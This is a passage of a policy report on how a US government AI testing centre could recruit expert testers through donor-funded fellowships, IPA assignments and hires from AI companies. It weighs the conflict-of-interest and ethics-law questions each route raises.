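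Placements usually start in the summer. Horizon pays the salary, while the host supervises the fellow and directs the work. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that a fellow may get a second term, and can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress or an agency. When the fellowship ends, the fellow needs a new job, and the host loses its expert unless it can hire the fellow itself.

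Placing an expert through the regular fellowship takes at least nine months from the application deadline, nearly three times the 101-day average for an ordinary federal hire. That is too slow for an agency that suddenly needs another tester. The process looks quicker to a host, because a trained candidate appears in the spring and starts work a few months later.

### TechCongress

TechCongress places technologists with members and committees of Congress. Its founder started it in 2015 after needing such help while working as a congressional staffer, according to New America, a think tank. Applicants must be US citizens or qualify for DACA, the programme that protects some immigrants who arrived as children. They don't need a technical degree, but they must understand how technology works and be able to explain it to laypeople.

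The selection process takes eight to ten weeks, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*. Applicants submit two essays, a policy memo and a résumé with their name removed, so the first reviewers cannot identify them. Two interviews and reference checks follow. Fellows start in January with three weeks of classes on subjects such as floor procedure and oversight letters, and visits to universities, campaign groups and technology companies. They spend the next three weeks finding a congressional office to host them, and usually start work there by mid-February.

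The programme is small. It placed 14 fellows in 2025 and hoped to recruit 20 for 2026, but TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists only 15. Its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) counts 130 fellows in total by December 2025, so the 2026 class brings the total to about 145. TechCongress refuses corporate money and says no funder provides more than 20% of its budget.

According to TechCongress' *Our Impact*, some fellows have helped organise the Senate hearing at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified, and managed an investigation into the allegations of Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. Nine of the 15 fellows in the 2026 class have AI in their portfolios. Of these, Rae Moar probably comes closest to overseeing government AI monitors, since she covers federal technology, including AI, for the Democratic staff of the House oversight committee. TechCongress does not list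 AI testing as a subject for any of the 15 fellows.

In 2024, TechCongress tried to place people closer to AI testing by recruiting for a one-time, 12-month fellowship in the executive branch. Possible hosts included the Commerce, Energy, State and Homeland Security departments. TechCongress' *AI Security Fellowship* describes possible tasks such as researching red teaming, preparing threat assessments and advising engineers who were building automated tests of what models can do. The stipend was $190,000, according to WISP's *The AI Safety Fellowship*, about twice what TechCongress pays its senior fellows in Congress. TechCongress designed the fellowship around President Biden's AI order, which has since been revoked. There seems to be no published account of how many fellows served or what they achieved.

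### Horizon

The Horizon Institute for Public Service was founded in 2022, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). Its fellowship began inside Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that also funds work on AI risks. Open Philanthropy gave almost $3 million to support the first class of 15 fellows in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows by January 2026 and was training another 35, its largest class yet, according to its *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). Its latest round drew well over 1,000 applications, according to its *Program Director (Talent)*, so Horizon accepted at most about 3.5% of applicants. Candidates can come from any profession, including law, medicine and history, if they know a relevant technology well. According to Horizon, the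 regular fellowship requires permission to work in the United States but not citizenship. Many agency posts would still be closed to non-citizens.

The table gives Horizon's terms for 2027 beside those TechCongress published in *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, which covers 2027, and *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, which covers 2026.

| Level | Usual experience | Pay, annual rate | Length | Hosts |
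|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress fellow | 2–6 years | $78,000 | 10 months | Congress |
| TechCongress senior fellow | 8 years or more | $96,750 | 12 months | Congress |
| Horizon junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months | Think tanks |
| Horizon fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months, renewable | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |
| Horizon senior fellow | 12 years or more | $190,000 or more | 12 months, renewable | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |

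Horizon's fellows also get $17,000 a year towards benefits. The programme's middle salary has risen from $105,000 in 2023 to $113,000 for the 2026 class and $130,000 for 2027. Zwetsloot argued in 2023 that the programme should not pay so much that it attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

That argument fits less well with Horizon's newest scheme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries of $170,000 to $200,000 or more for fellows and at least $250,000 for senior fellows. The maximum salary at CAISI is $197,200, so a senior fellow who took a permanent job there would take a pay cut of more than $50,000 a year. Horizon presumably decided it could not recruit experienced people for less.

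The Rapid Response scheme is nevertheless the most promising for a testing body. It places experienced people in executive branch offices that deal with AI security as quickly as it can, and evaluation is one of the skills it looks for. Applicants must be US citizens, and a past or current security clearance is an advantage. A few fellows may work outside Washington, in cities such as San Francisco, where CAISI has an office. Applications closed in July 2026, so it is too early to know how well the scheme works.

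Published examples of Horizon fellows' work are mostly policy work. One fellow helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks, and others have worked on auditing AI tools for equity and on Russian biotechnology research. The health project shows that a fellow can do operational work in a new, understaffed office, but it is little evidence of whether fellows can evaluate an advanced model.

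Horizon now has several funders besides Open Philanthropy. In 2024 it received $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Both organisations pass on money from other donors. Horizon also makes grants, and Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists the TechCongress Foundation among the recipients, so the two programmes are not entirely separate. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes critics who object to fellows working on policies in which their funders have an interest.

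### Fellowships that the government runs

The government also runs its own fellowships, which avoid the problem of private donors. The General Services Administration (GSA), which supplies technology and other services to the rest of government, runs the Presidential Innovation Fellows programme. The programme recruits experienced technologists for a year, with a possible second. Agencies apply to host fellows, and the programme interviews both the agencies and the candidates, according to the Presidential Innovation Fellows' *Work with us*. GSA reported that more than 2,500 people applied for the programme's 2024 AI class.

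That class was the first to work only on AI. Its hosts included the State and Energy departments and the White House budget office, according to Government Technology. The fellows are senior advisers to agency leaders, mainly on delivering public services. One earlier fellow, Olivia Zhu, later helped run AI policy at the White House science office, so the programme can lead to oversight work even when the fellowship is about adopting AI.

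The US Digital Corps, also based at GSA, is for people early in their careers. Its largest class yet graduated in July (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). In Kuang's *Celebrating largest ever Digital Corps graduating cohort*, Greg Barbaccia, acting director of GSA's Technology Transformation Services, pointed out that its fellows worked at more than a dozen agencies but kept a common base at GSA. This lets fellows who face similar problems in different agencies compare notes. A small testing team could use the same arrangement to keep in touch with AI specialists at the energy and defence departments.

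Neither scheme is designed to supply model testers. In Britain, the government launched a 12-month AI fellowship with a $1 million grant from Meta to the Alan Turing Institute, but its fellows build tools for public services. A government that wants testers from its fellowships would need to create a model-testing track, as it would with Tech Force.

### Borrowing staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

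A fellow needs some legal status to work in a federal agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flexible Hiring Resources for Federal Managers* (2023) covers two main options. Under the fellowship exception in Schedule A, the agency appoints the fellow as a temporary federal employee. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), the fellow stays an employee of a university or nonprofit, which assigns them to the agency.

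IPA assignments are well suited to fellowships because they let a person work at an agency while employed by another organization. State and local governments can also lend staff this way, but companies cannot, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Benefits, Challenges and Potential of Federal Public-Private Talent Exchanges*. The agency and the lender agree on the duties, the length of the assignment and whether the agency will pay all, some or none of the cost. The agency does not need to hold an open competition.

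A nonprofit must first show that it qualifies by giving the agency its founding documents, proof of its tax status, and evidence that one of its main functions is to provide services such as research, advice or education to governments or universities, according to the federal regulations on eCFR. An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it for another two if both sides benefit. After four continuous years, the person must return to the home employer for at least 12 months before another assignment, according to AcqNotes.

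The act also allows part-time work. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *IPA Toolkit* describes assignments that took from 5% to 100% of a person's time. That office, a GSA team that tests whether government programmes work, has also used assignments for which it paid nothing, and notes that an academic on sabbatical may not need reimbursement. CAISI could borrow a statistician one day a week, which would be much easier than persuading a tenured professor to resign.

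Presidents of both parties have used the act to bring AI experts into the White House, as Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who advised President Biden on AI, pointed out in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. But the arrangement makes it less clear whom assignees answer to, because they take instructions from the agency while their job, and often their salary, still depends on someone else.

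### How many fellows monitor AI?

Nobody seems to have published the number of fellows who have worked in AI monitoring bodies. TechCongress's regular fellows all go to Congress, so none of its 2026 class will work in one. Horizon lists the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, among its past hosts, but doesn't say how many fellows went there or how many of those tested AI. It also doesn't say how its 80 or more placements are divided among agencies, Congress and think tanks, though its junior fellows can go only to think tanks.

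CAISI has not published a count of its guest researchers or nonprofit collaborators either. Government records might not settle the question quickly, because agencies have not had to send their IPA agreements to OPM since 1997, so OPM may not hold a full list. CAISI and Horizon should each say whether their programmes supply testers or mainly policy advisers. Each could do so in a sentence, and donors and members of Congress cannot otherwise tell.

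### What the success rates count

Horizon advertised a 100% placement rate in January 2026 and a "nearly 100%" matching rate that summer. TechCongress says that no fellow has ever failed to find a host. Both records are much better than that of the Presidential Management Fellows program, where half of the finalists never got a federal job. But the Horizon and TechCongress figures count only people who had already won a fellowship, which excludes almost everyone who applied.

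Accepting a fellow is also an easy choice for hosts, because a congressional office that takes a TechCongress fellow gets a trained adviser whose stipend someone else pays. A full placement rate shows that offices want such help when it is free or nearly so, but not that they would pay for it or that the fellow was good at the job. Horizon also counts posts at think tanks as placements.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written when Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows, reported that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their charitable giving, relied partly on interviews with fellows and said it was too early to judge the effect on their careers confidently. More recently, Horizon reported that over 90% of alumni had moved into full-time jobs in "policy and government".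 This figure would include someone who left a Senate office for a think tank, and it doesn't show how long alumni stayed.

TechCongress says that about a third of its alumni stay in government, a third join think tanks or other civil society groups, and a third return to industry in jobs that involve more policy. It has also said that over two-thirds stay in the "public sector", which seems to fit these figures only if the public sector includes think tanks and civil society. The firmest figure is much lower than two-thirds, with 35 of its 130 fellows, or 27%, becoming full-time congressional staff. That is still a respectable result given how few technologists work in Congress.

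Selection explains some, perhaps much, of these results. Zwetsloot said Horizon has to choose people willing to work for public salaries in the long run. Many of them might have entered government without a fellowship, so the programme cannot be credited with every alumnus who stays. Measuring its effect would require knowing what similar people did without it.

*How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* by the People Lab, a Harvard research group, comes closest to answering that question. It uses data on more than 2,000 applicants to four American public service fellowships. It compares how the careers of fellows and unsuccessful finalists changed over time, which accounts for some of the differences between the two groups before the fellowship. In the year after the programme, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to have a government job. The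 gap then narrowed but was still statistically significant eight years after the fellowship began.

A gain of 30 points is large. If 100 fellows resembled those in the study, about 30 would hold a government job the next year because of the fellowship. This is good evidence that fellowships can change careers. A raw retention rate of 90% exaggerates the effect because it includes fellows who would have had a government job anyway.

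The result may not carry over to AI experts. None of the four programmes specialises in technology, and one, the Presidential Management Fellows, placed people directly in federal jobs. Some of its finalists did not become fellows because no agency hired them, so part of the gap could reflect agencies' judgement of the candidates. The effect could be smaller for machine learning researchers, because a company may offer them several times the salary when the fellowship ends, or larger, if few of them would otherwise consider government.

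Horizon could fairly cheaply compare its fellows' careers with those of its rejected finalists by tracking the finalists through their public career profiles, as the People Lab did. If it counted government jobs separately from think tank jobs, the comparison would be far more informative than another placement rate.

### Which work suits a fellow

Fellowships suit Congress because a technologist can explain a model's test results to a senator, draft questions for a hearing or help write a bill within a few months of arriving. TechCongress says its fellows rarely get legislation passed during their terms, and it defines success more by what they learn. But a draft bill or a good set of questions is still useful to the office after the fellow leaves. TechCongress fellows don't need a security clearance, although committees that handle classified information may be reluctant to host fellows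 without one.

Fellowships are a much worse fit for a long-running evaluation programme. To tell whether models are becoming more dangerous, a team has to run comparable tests on successive models, know why earlier results looked odd and keep the trust of the companies that provide access. A fellow on a 12-month term might need two or three months to learn the software and would leave just after becoming really useful. If the job required Top Secret clearance, the wait could use up most of the term. A second year would help a lot, and a four-year IPA assignment would solve most of the problem if funding continued.

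Some testing work can be finished within a fellowship. CAISI wants a technical report on how to estimate the uncertainty in its results, and a visiting statistician could write one in a year. A fellow could also check whether a set of benchmarks is statistically sound, or run a single study of how much AI raises productivity. The permanent staff could keep using the results after the fellow left. A biologist on a fellowship could likewise write and review test questions, if the work didn't depend on classified information.

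A Horizon senior fellow costs at least $207,000 a year in salary and benefits, about 2% of CAISI's budget, and the host agency may pay none of it. A manager with a small budget may therefore be tempted to fill half a testing team with fellows, and could then lose them when a grant ended. Zwetsloot himself said fellowships were "not a long-term solution by themselves" and that government needed permanent expertise. CAISI would be wise to pair every fellow with a permanent colleague who works on the same evaluation and can run it alone. If it cannot spare anyone for that, it should hire permanent staff before taking on fellows.

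## Deciding whether private donors may pay for government staff

CAISI could host a Horizon fellow at no cost to its budget, because donors would pay the salary. Since October 2023, when Politico published an investigation of Horizon and its main funder, Open Philanthropy, Americans have argued about whether government should accept such help. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz has publicly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its members think advanced AI could destroy humanity.

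### What Politico found

According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), which summarises an investigation, Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading Congress's work on AI rules with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each of whom had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

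Politico also alleged that the fellows had close ties to a network pushing Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks. Critics feared this focus would distract Congress from more immediate rules on technology companies.

The evidence for the placements and the funding is solid. The claim of influence rests mainly on opportunity, since the fellows worked in offices that were writing AI policy. Lazzaro doesn't mention any bill that a fellow changed to suit a donor, or any instruction from a donor to a fellow. Even without instructions, a fellow can influence a senator by being the only person in the office who understands the subject, though this influence is very hard to trace.

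Lazzaro calls the influence covert, which is only partly fair. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, a public call for applications for 2023 placements, listed the pay, the kinds of organization that would host fellows, and the likely duties, which in Congress included drafting legislation. But a campaigner who met a fellow in a senator's office might well not have known who paid the fellow's salary.

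### The dispute since 2023

In autumn 2025 the Washington Examiner counted Horizon fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, and reported others at the White House and the departments of Defense and Commerce. It reported that one fellow, while at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, supported export controls that limit sales of advanced chips to China. Another, at the Commerce Department bureau that administers such controls, studied whether they could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Many effective altruists favour these controls. Both fellows later received offers to stay in government.

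The newspaper's most striking example was Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. The timing is weak evidence that the fellow influenced the bill, because people also support export controls out of concern about China's military, as the Washington Examiner acknowledged.

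Some of the same donors also fund journalists. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* described the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters in newsrooms and pays their salaries. Open Philanthropy was its largest donor. Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write, a defence that closely resembles Horizon's.

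By September 2026, the donors' philosophy, effective altruism, had itself become a political target. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that one of its senior officials had called the movement's ideology "dangerous". They see the attacks partly as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to regulation.

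Horizon is hard to place on one side of this dispute. Its 2023 board included Michael Kratsios, according to Cause IQ, which compiles nonprofits' tax filings. Kratsios now directs President Trump's science and technology office, as FedScoop noted in 2026.

### Who pays Horizon

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025 (Coefficient Giving 2025). It no longer runs the fellowship that became Horizon's, but it still makes grants and advises other donors. In 2024 it directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give. Coefficient Giving said this outside money had more than doubled in 2025 and that it was turning its programmes into funds that several donors could join.

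Tax filings compiled by Grantable list $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024.

| Funder | Amount | Share | Original donor public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | $11.8 million | 39% | Yes |
| National Philanthropic Trust | $7.5 million | 25% | No |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6.5 million | 22% | No |
| Vanguard Charitable | $3.4 million | 11% | No |
| Seven others | About $0.9 million | 3% | Varies |

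The three funders marked "No" manage donor-advised funds. A donor gives money to the fund, gets the tax deduction and recommends where it should go, but the fund doesn't have to name that donor. About 58% of the recorded money therefore came from people the public cannot identify. Good Ventures' true share may be higher than 39%, because Open Philanthropy has made many of its grants through a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. If all of that foundation's money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, their share would be 61%.

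These figures are unreliable for any single year. Horizon reported only $3.9 million in contributions for 2023, the year Grantable records the $11.8 million grant, probably because the two sets of accounts assign a multi-year grant to different years. The figures also stop at 2024, so they don't show what Coefficient Giving contributes today.

### Do donors choose the government's experts?

Critics argue that whoever pays for experts decides which kinds of expertise the government gets. Horizon replies in its programme description, reprinted by Opportunity Desk (2026), that hosts make that choice and "fully" supervise and direct the work. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and does not screen applicants for ideology. It has also said it will refuse money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes.

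This is a good answer to the charge that donors direct the work, but hosts can choose only from the candidates Horizon offers. A senator who wanted an expert on AI and wages might find that Horizon had none to offer, while a colleague interested in engineered viruses could choose from several. Open Philanthropy said in its original invitation that it wanted people interested in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, because managing those effects was one of its "top priorities". It also had a say after the placement began, since a second term needed its agreement as well as the fellow's and the host's.

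Horizon became independent soon afterward. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that the relationship had been "hands-off" from the start. The size of the Good Ventures grant, $11.8 million, may have helped. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first independent year, so the grant would have covered more than four such years. A donor who has already handed over several years' money has less power to object to a particular fellow than one who decides each year whether to renew. Still, an organisation that hopes for another grant has a reason to keep its largest donor happy.

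Supporters also point out that without donors, the government often gets no expert at all. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government, according to Founders Pledge, which blames slow hiring and low pay and thinks philanthropy has to fill part of the gap. CAISI's budget is only $10 million, which strengthens this argument. The argument justifies letting donors pay for some experts, but it gives little guidance on who should choose them.

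### Long-term risks and present harms

A related complaint is that these fellows draw attention to disasters that may never happen and away from harms that people already suffer, such as biased hiring software. Zwetsloot replied that fellows and hosts set the agenda together. His examples included auditing AI tools for equity. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows' opinions varied widely and that some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments.

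Horizon could settle this dispute by publishing a list of the main subjects each fellow worked on. A few examples on either side are not enough. If three-quarters of the work concerned catastrophic risks, the critics would have a point even if no donor had ever spoken to a fellow.

The complaint has also lost some of its force. In 2023 a model that could break into a corporate network by itself was a long-term risk, but by 2026 government testers were measuring that ability. The administration also sets much of the agenda at CAISI, so a fellow there has less freedom to choose subjects than one in a senator's office. The remaining danger is smaller and more technical, in that a team with a donor-paid biologist and no donor-paid expert on discrimination will probably build the biology test first.

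### Links to AI companies

Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, who then led it, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Moskovitz later invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the press that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest.

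Stretton's description is too strong. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon says it accepts no corporate or government money, and a foundation that once gave to OpenAI is not the same as OpenAI. Asked about fellows who come from AI companies, Zwetsloot, who had briefly been an OpenAI contractor, said that having worked for such a company doesn't make someone its supporter, and that some former employees are quite critical of what they saw.

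Even so, an investment is a more serious problem than an opinion. A donor who owns part of Anthropic could gain if a government test found problems in a rival's model, or lose if it found problems in Anthropic's. The connection is remote for a fellow in Congress who answers general questions about AI, but it would be direct at CAISI, which tests models from named companies. A developer that disliked its results could easily attack them by pointing to the donor's investment, and CAISI would struggle to prove that the fellow had acted properly, even if they had.

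### What the public can find out

Of the critics' complaints, secrecy is the easiest for Horizon to resolve. Horizon already publishes profiles of some fellows, and the Washington Examiner found both of its export-control examples in those profiles. Horizon's tax filings show which organisations gave it money, but they appear after a long delay and cannot identify the people behind a donor-advised fund. A reader can learn that Horizon received $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust, but not whether an investor in AI companies gave it.

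Private donors also pay for some journalists. A Tarbell fellow at NBC News, for example, reported on accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence opponents, including the Future of Life Institute. NBC disclosed that the institute helped fund Tarbell, which paid the reporter's salary, so readers could discount the story if they wished. People who deal with a Senate office rarely get a similar notice about its fellows.

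### What the law allows

Section 209 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for executive branch employees to accept a salary, or any addition to their salary, from an outside source for their federal work. Making such a payment is also a crime. Congress first passed the ban in 1917, after complaints that private foundations were paying people who worked at the federal Bureau of Education. The law allows payments from state and local governments, and it exempts special government employees and people who serve without federal pay.

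Assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) get around the ban in a different way. The act treats a person on loan to an agency as a federal employee under section 209, but lets the lending organization keep paying the person's salary. This exception covers only the ordinary salary. If a donor sent a fellow a $20,000 bonus for good work at CAISI, both could be breaking the law.

The agency also needs to check that the fellow is the lender's employee. OPM's regulations require someone on an IPA assignment to have worked for the lender for at least 90 days in a career position. Horizon starts paying its fellows a full-time salary only when their placement begins. An agency that wants a Horizon fellow should therefore ask early which legal route the fellow will use.

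A separate statute, section 208, bars executive branch employees from working on particular matters that affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. A fellow employed by Horizon could not help decide whether an agency gave Horizon a contract. But the law does not automatically cover the interests of Horizon's donors. The same fellow could lawfully test a model from a company in which a major donor had invested, although the agency might still assign someone else because of general ethics rules on impartiality.

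The IPA does not seem to let nonprofits pay fellows in Congress, although Lazzaro and the Washington Examiner wrote that it does. The act covers executive agencies, the courts and a few legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but it does not list the offices of senators and representatives. Section 209 does not apply to congressional staff either, so each chamber's own rules govern fellows there.

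In the Senate, Rule 41 applies when someone works in an office for more than four weeks on outside pay. The supervisor must report who is paying and how much to the Ethics Committee at the start, every quarter and at the end. Anyone who works full-time for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The House Ethics Manual allows outside sponsors to pay fellows if the programme is mainly educational. The office may not give these fellows duties that benefit the sponsor, other than by adding to the fellows' knowledge.

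| | Executive agency | Senate office |
|---|---|---|
| Outside pay for official work | A crime, with exceptions | Allowed |
| Usual basis for a donor-funded fellow | IPA agreement with an eligible nonprofit | Senate Rule 41 |
| Conflicts of interest | Criminal law and federal ethics rules | The Senate's code of conduct |
| Who must learn the source of pay | The agency | The Ethics Committee |
| Freedom of Information Act requests | Possible | Not possible |

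The strictness of the House's rule depends on what counts as a benefit. A fellow who drafts a cautious AI bill has arguably benefited the foundation paying for the fellowship if that foundation's purpose is to make AI policy more cautious. If only money counts as a benefit, almost any bill would comply with the rule. Neither chamber's rules really deal with a donor who wants to change policy but expects no profit from it.

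The stricter law for agencies makes sense. Senators are openly political, regularly hear from lobbyists and can be voted out, whereas a testing body is of little use unless people on all sides believe its results.

### Older fellowships and company money

Private donors were paying for government fellows long before the AI dispute. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. Scientific societies pay for most of these congressional fellows, while agencies usually pay for the AAAS fellows they host. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health charity, has sent health professionals to Congress for about as long. Few people consider either programme scandalous, even though the sponsors have interests of their own. A physics society would like more public money for physics, for example, and a health foundation has opinions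 about insurance.

The older programmes are also financially linked to the newer ones. According to Impala, Horizon has given $150,000 to AAAS and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists. Keeping Horizon's money out of government would therefore require tracing it through several respected organisations.

In December 2023, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI were helping to pay, through AAAS, for a group of AI fellows in Senate offices. Critics raised the same concern about conflicts of interest, with better reason, because these companies stood to gain or lose directly from laws the fellows might work on. AAAS's good reputation and long experience did not change its donors' stake in those laws.

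Most people who object to Horizon are therefore concerned partly about these donors, who are few, very rich and connected to AI companies. They don't seem to object to private money as such. A society of chemists that pays for one fellow among dozens has much less power than a foundation that provides two-fifths of a programme's money.

The donors' views explain much of the remaining criticism. In 2023, critics feared that worry about distant catastrophes would spare technology companies from regulation. Trump officials now fear that it will lead to too much regulation. Both groups could be right about different fellows, but either would probably complain less if the same foundation paid for people who shared the group's opinions. A host office should ignore that part of the argument. It can accept a good engineer while disagreeing with the donor's philosophy, and it should be just as careful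 with money from donors it likes.

### Safeguards and their costs

Publishing the funding sources is the easiest safeguard. A host could list each outside-funded fellow on its website, with the fellow's employer, subjects and dates, and name every donor who provided more than, say, 5% of the programme's money. The fellow could mention the arrangement at the start of meetings with outsiders. This would take a few hours a year. The programme would bear a larger burden, because it could lose donors who insist on anonymity. If Horizon had refused all money from donor-advised funds whose donors would not be named, it could have lost up to 58% of its recorded grants. Many donors would probably agree to be named, though, and a host has good reason to be wary of one who would pay for its staff only anonymously.

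Pooling money from many donors reduces any one donor's power, but limiting each donor's share can shrink the total. If Horizon had applied TechCongress's 20% limit to Good Ventures and raised the same amount from everyone else, it could have accepted only about $4.6 million of Good Ventures' $11.8 million. Its total would have fallen by 24%, from $30.1 million to $22.9 million, a loss equivalent to roughly one fellow in four. Pooling does little good if one adviser decides where all the money goes. Coefficient Giving's new funds may combine money from ten families, but its own staff will presumably still recommend the grants. A limit should therefore apply to whoever chooses the recipients as well as to the donors.

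Limits on subject matter are harder to write. A ban on work in which the donor has a financial interest would be reasonable, but a ban on everything the donor cares about would rule out all work on AI policy. In Congress, a sensible limit would bar fellows from working on provisions that single out a company in which a major donor has invested. They could still explain test results, prepare hearings and draft general rules, but the office would lose some help when it most wanted it.

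Recusal means that a fellow steps aside from a particular matter. At CAISI, a fellow would not test any company that had financial ties to a large donor or to the fellow's former employer. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a fellow who could not work on Anthropic or OpenAI would miss a large part of the centre's most important testing, and a permanent colleague would have to take it on. Recusal also requires knowing who the donors are, so it cannot work with anonymous donations.

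Whatever other safeguards it adopts, the host should take two precautions that cost nothing. It should decide alone whether to renew a fellow, unlike the hosts in Open Philanthropy's original scheme, and it should not send the programme or its donors reports on the substance of the fellow's work.

Public funding would remove the problem. A standard Horizon fellow costs $147,000 a year in salary and benefits, so paying for one in each of the 15 congressional offices that the Washington Examiner counted would cost about $2.2 million a year. Congress could easily afford that, but each office would have to find its $147,000 in a budget that already pays for other staff.

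Congress has shown some interest in publicly funded technical staff. In testimony to House appropriators in March 2026, Wilson (2026) asked for a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office and reported that staff in every training session on Capitol Hill felt behind on AI. Wilson's main concern was how Congress uses AI, but a permanent office could also employ people who understand how to test it. The House Ways and Means Committee has advanced a bill to create a fellowship for data scientists at the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency. Democrats complained that the Trump administration had cut the same kind of job there a year earlier. Public funding raises fewer concerns about outside influence than donor funding, but it can be withdrawn just as quickly.

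Paying one fellow with public money would take about 1.5% of CAISI's budget. CAISI should use public money for anyone who tests a named company's model or decides what the result means. It could reasonably let donors pay for a visiting statistician, since permanent staff can check the mathematics without having to trust the donor.

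## Handling new hires' ties to AI companies

Many of the people best able to test advanced models have direct ties to the companies that CAISI tests, whereas a statistician paid by a donor has at most an indirect link. These experts learned how the models work by building them at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, they may own shares in those companies, and they may want to go back. The government loses much of the available expertise if it refuses to hire them, but hiring them without precautions may give it testers who have a reason to go easy on a particular company.

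American law mostly allows the government to hire people with ties to AI companies, and is then meant to remove the conflict of interest. This is harder in AI than in most industries because staff own so much equity. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute argues that experts hesitate to join the government because they would have to sell most of their shares. It also cites a report that over 80% of staff at Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, have become millionaires.

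### What a recruit must disclose and avoid

Recruits first list their finances. Senior officials file public reports, while many other staff whose decisions could affect companies file confidential ones. New employees in these posts normally have 30 days to file. Confidential filers report again each year, usually by February 15, according to the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees these rules. An ethics official at the hiring agency compares the list with the duties of the job. Recruits with a lot of equity should ask for this comparison before they resign from a company, since it may show that they could not do the new job.

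Section 208, the criminal law on financial conflicts, bars employees from participating personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that they know will directly and predictably affect their finances. A particular matter concerns specific people or companies, or a small identifiable group of them. Testing Anthropic's next model would normally be a particular matter for an engineer who owns Anthropic shares. Research on how to estimate the uncertainty in test scores probably would not be. It is less clear whether advising on a standard that only five developers would have to meet is a particular matter, so an engineer should ask an ethics lawyer first.

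Fedweek reported that the ethics office had told agencies to keep shareholders out of matters affecting the company even when an effect on the share price was unlikely, so the ban still applies to a single test.

Section 208's ban also covers shares owned by a spouse or minor child. A spouse's salary from a company triggers the ban only in matters affecting the spouse's own job, pay and benefits, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations*, last updated in August 2024. But a separate rule on impartiality covers matters in which the spouse's employer is a party. If a reasonable person would question the employee's impartiality, the employee needs the agency's permission to take part.

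The same impartiality rule generally applies to a recruit's former employer for one year, even if the recruit has sold every share. A former OpenAI engineer on a two-year term could therefore spend half of it unable to test OpenAI's models without permission. CAISI can give that permission if its need for the engineer is great enough.

Recusal is the simplest remedy when the company has little to do with the job. In an ethics agreement published by the Office of Government Ethics, one nominee kept vested stock units in Rent the Runway, a clothing rental company, and promised to stay out of matters affecting it. But an AI tester who kept shares in Anthropic would have to give up a large part of the job, because so much of it would affect the company.

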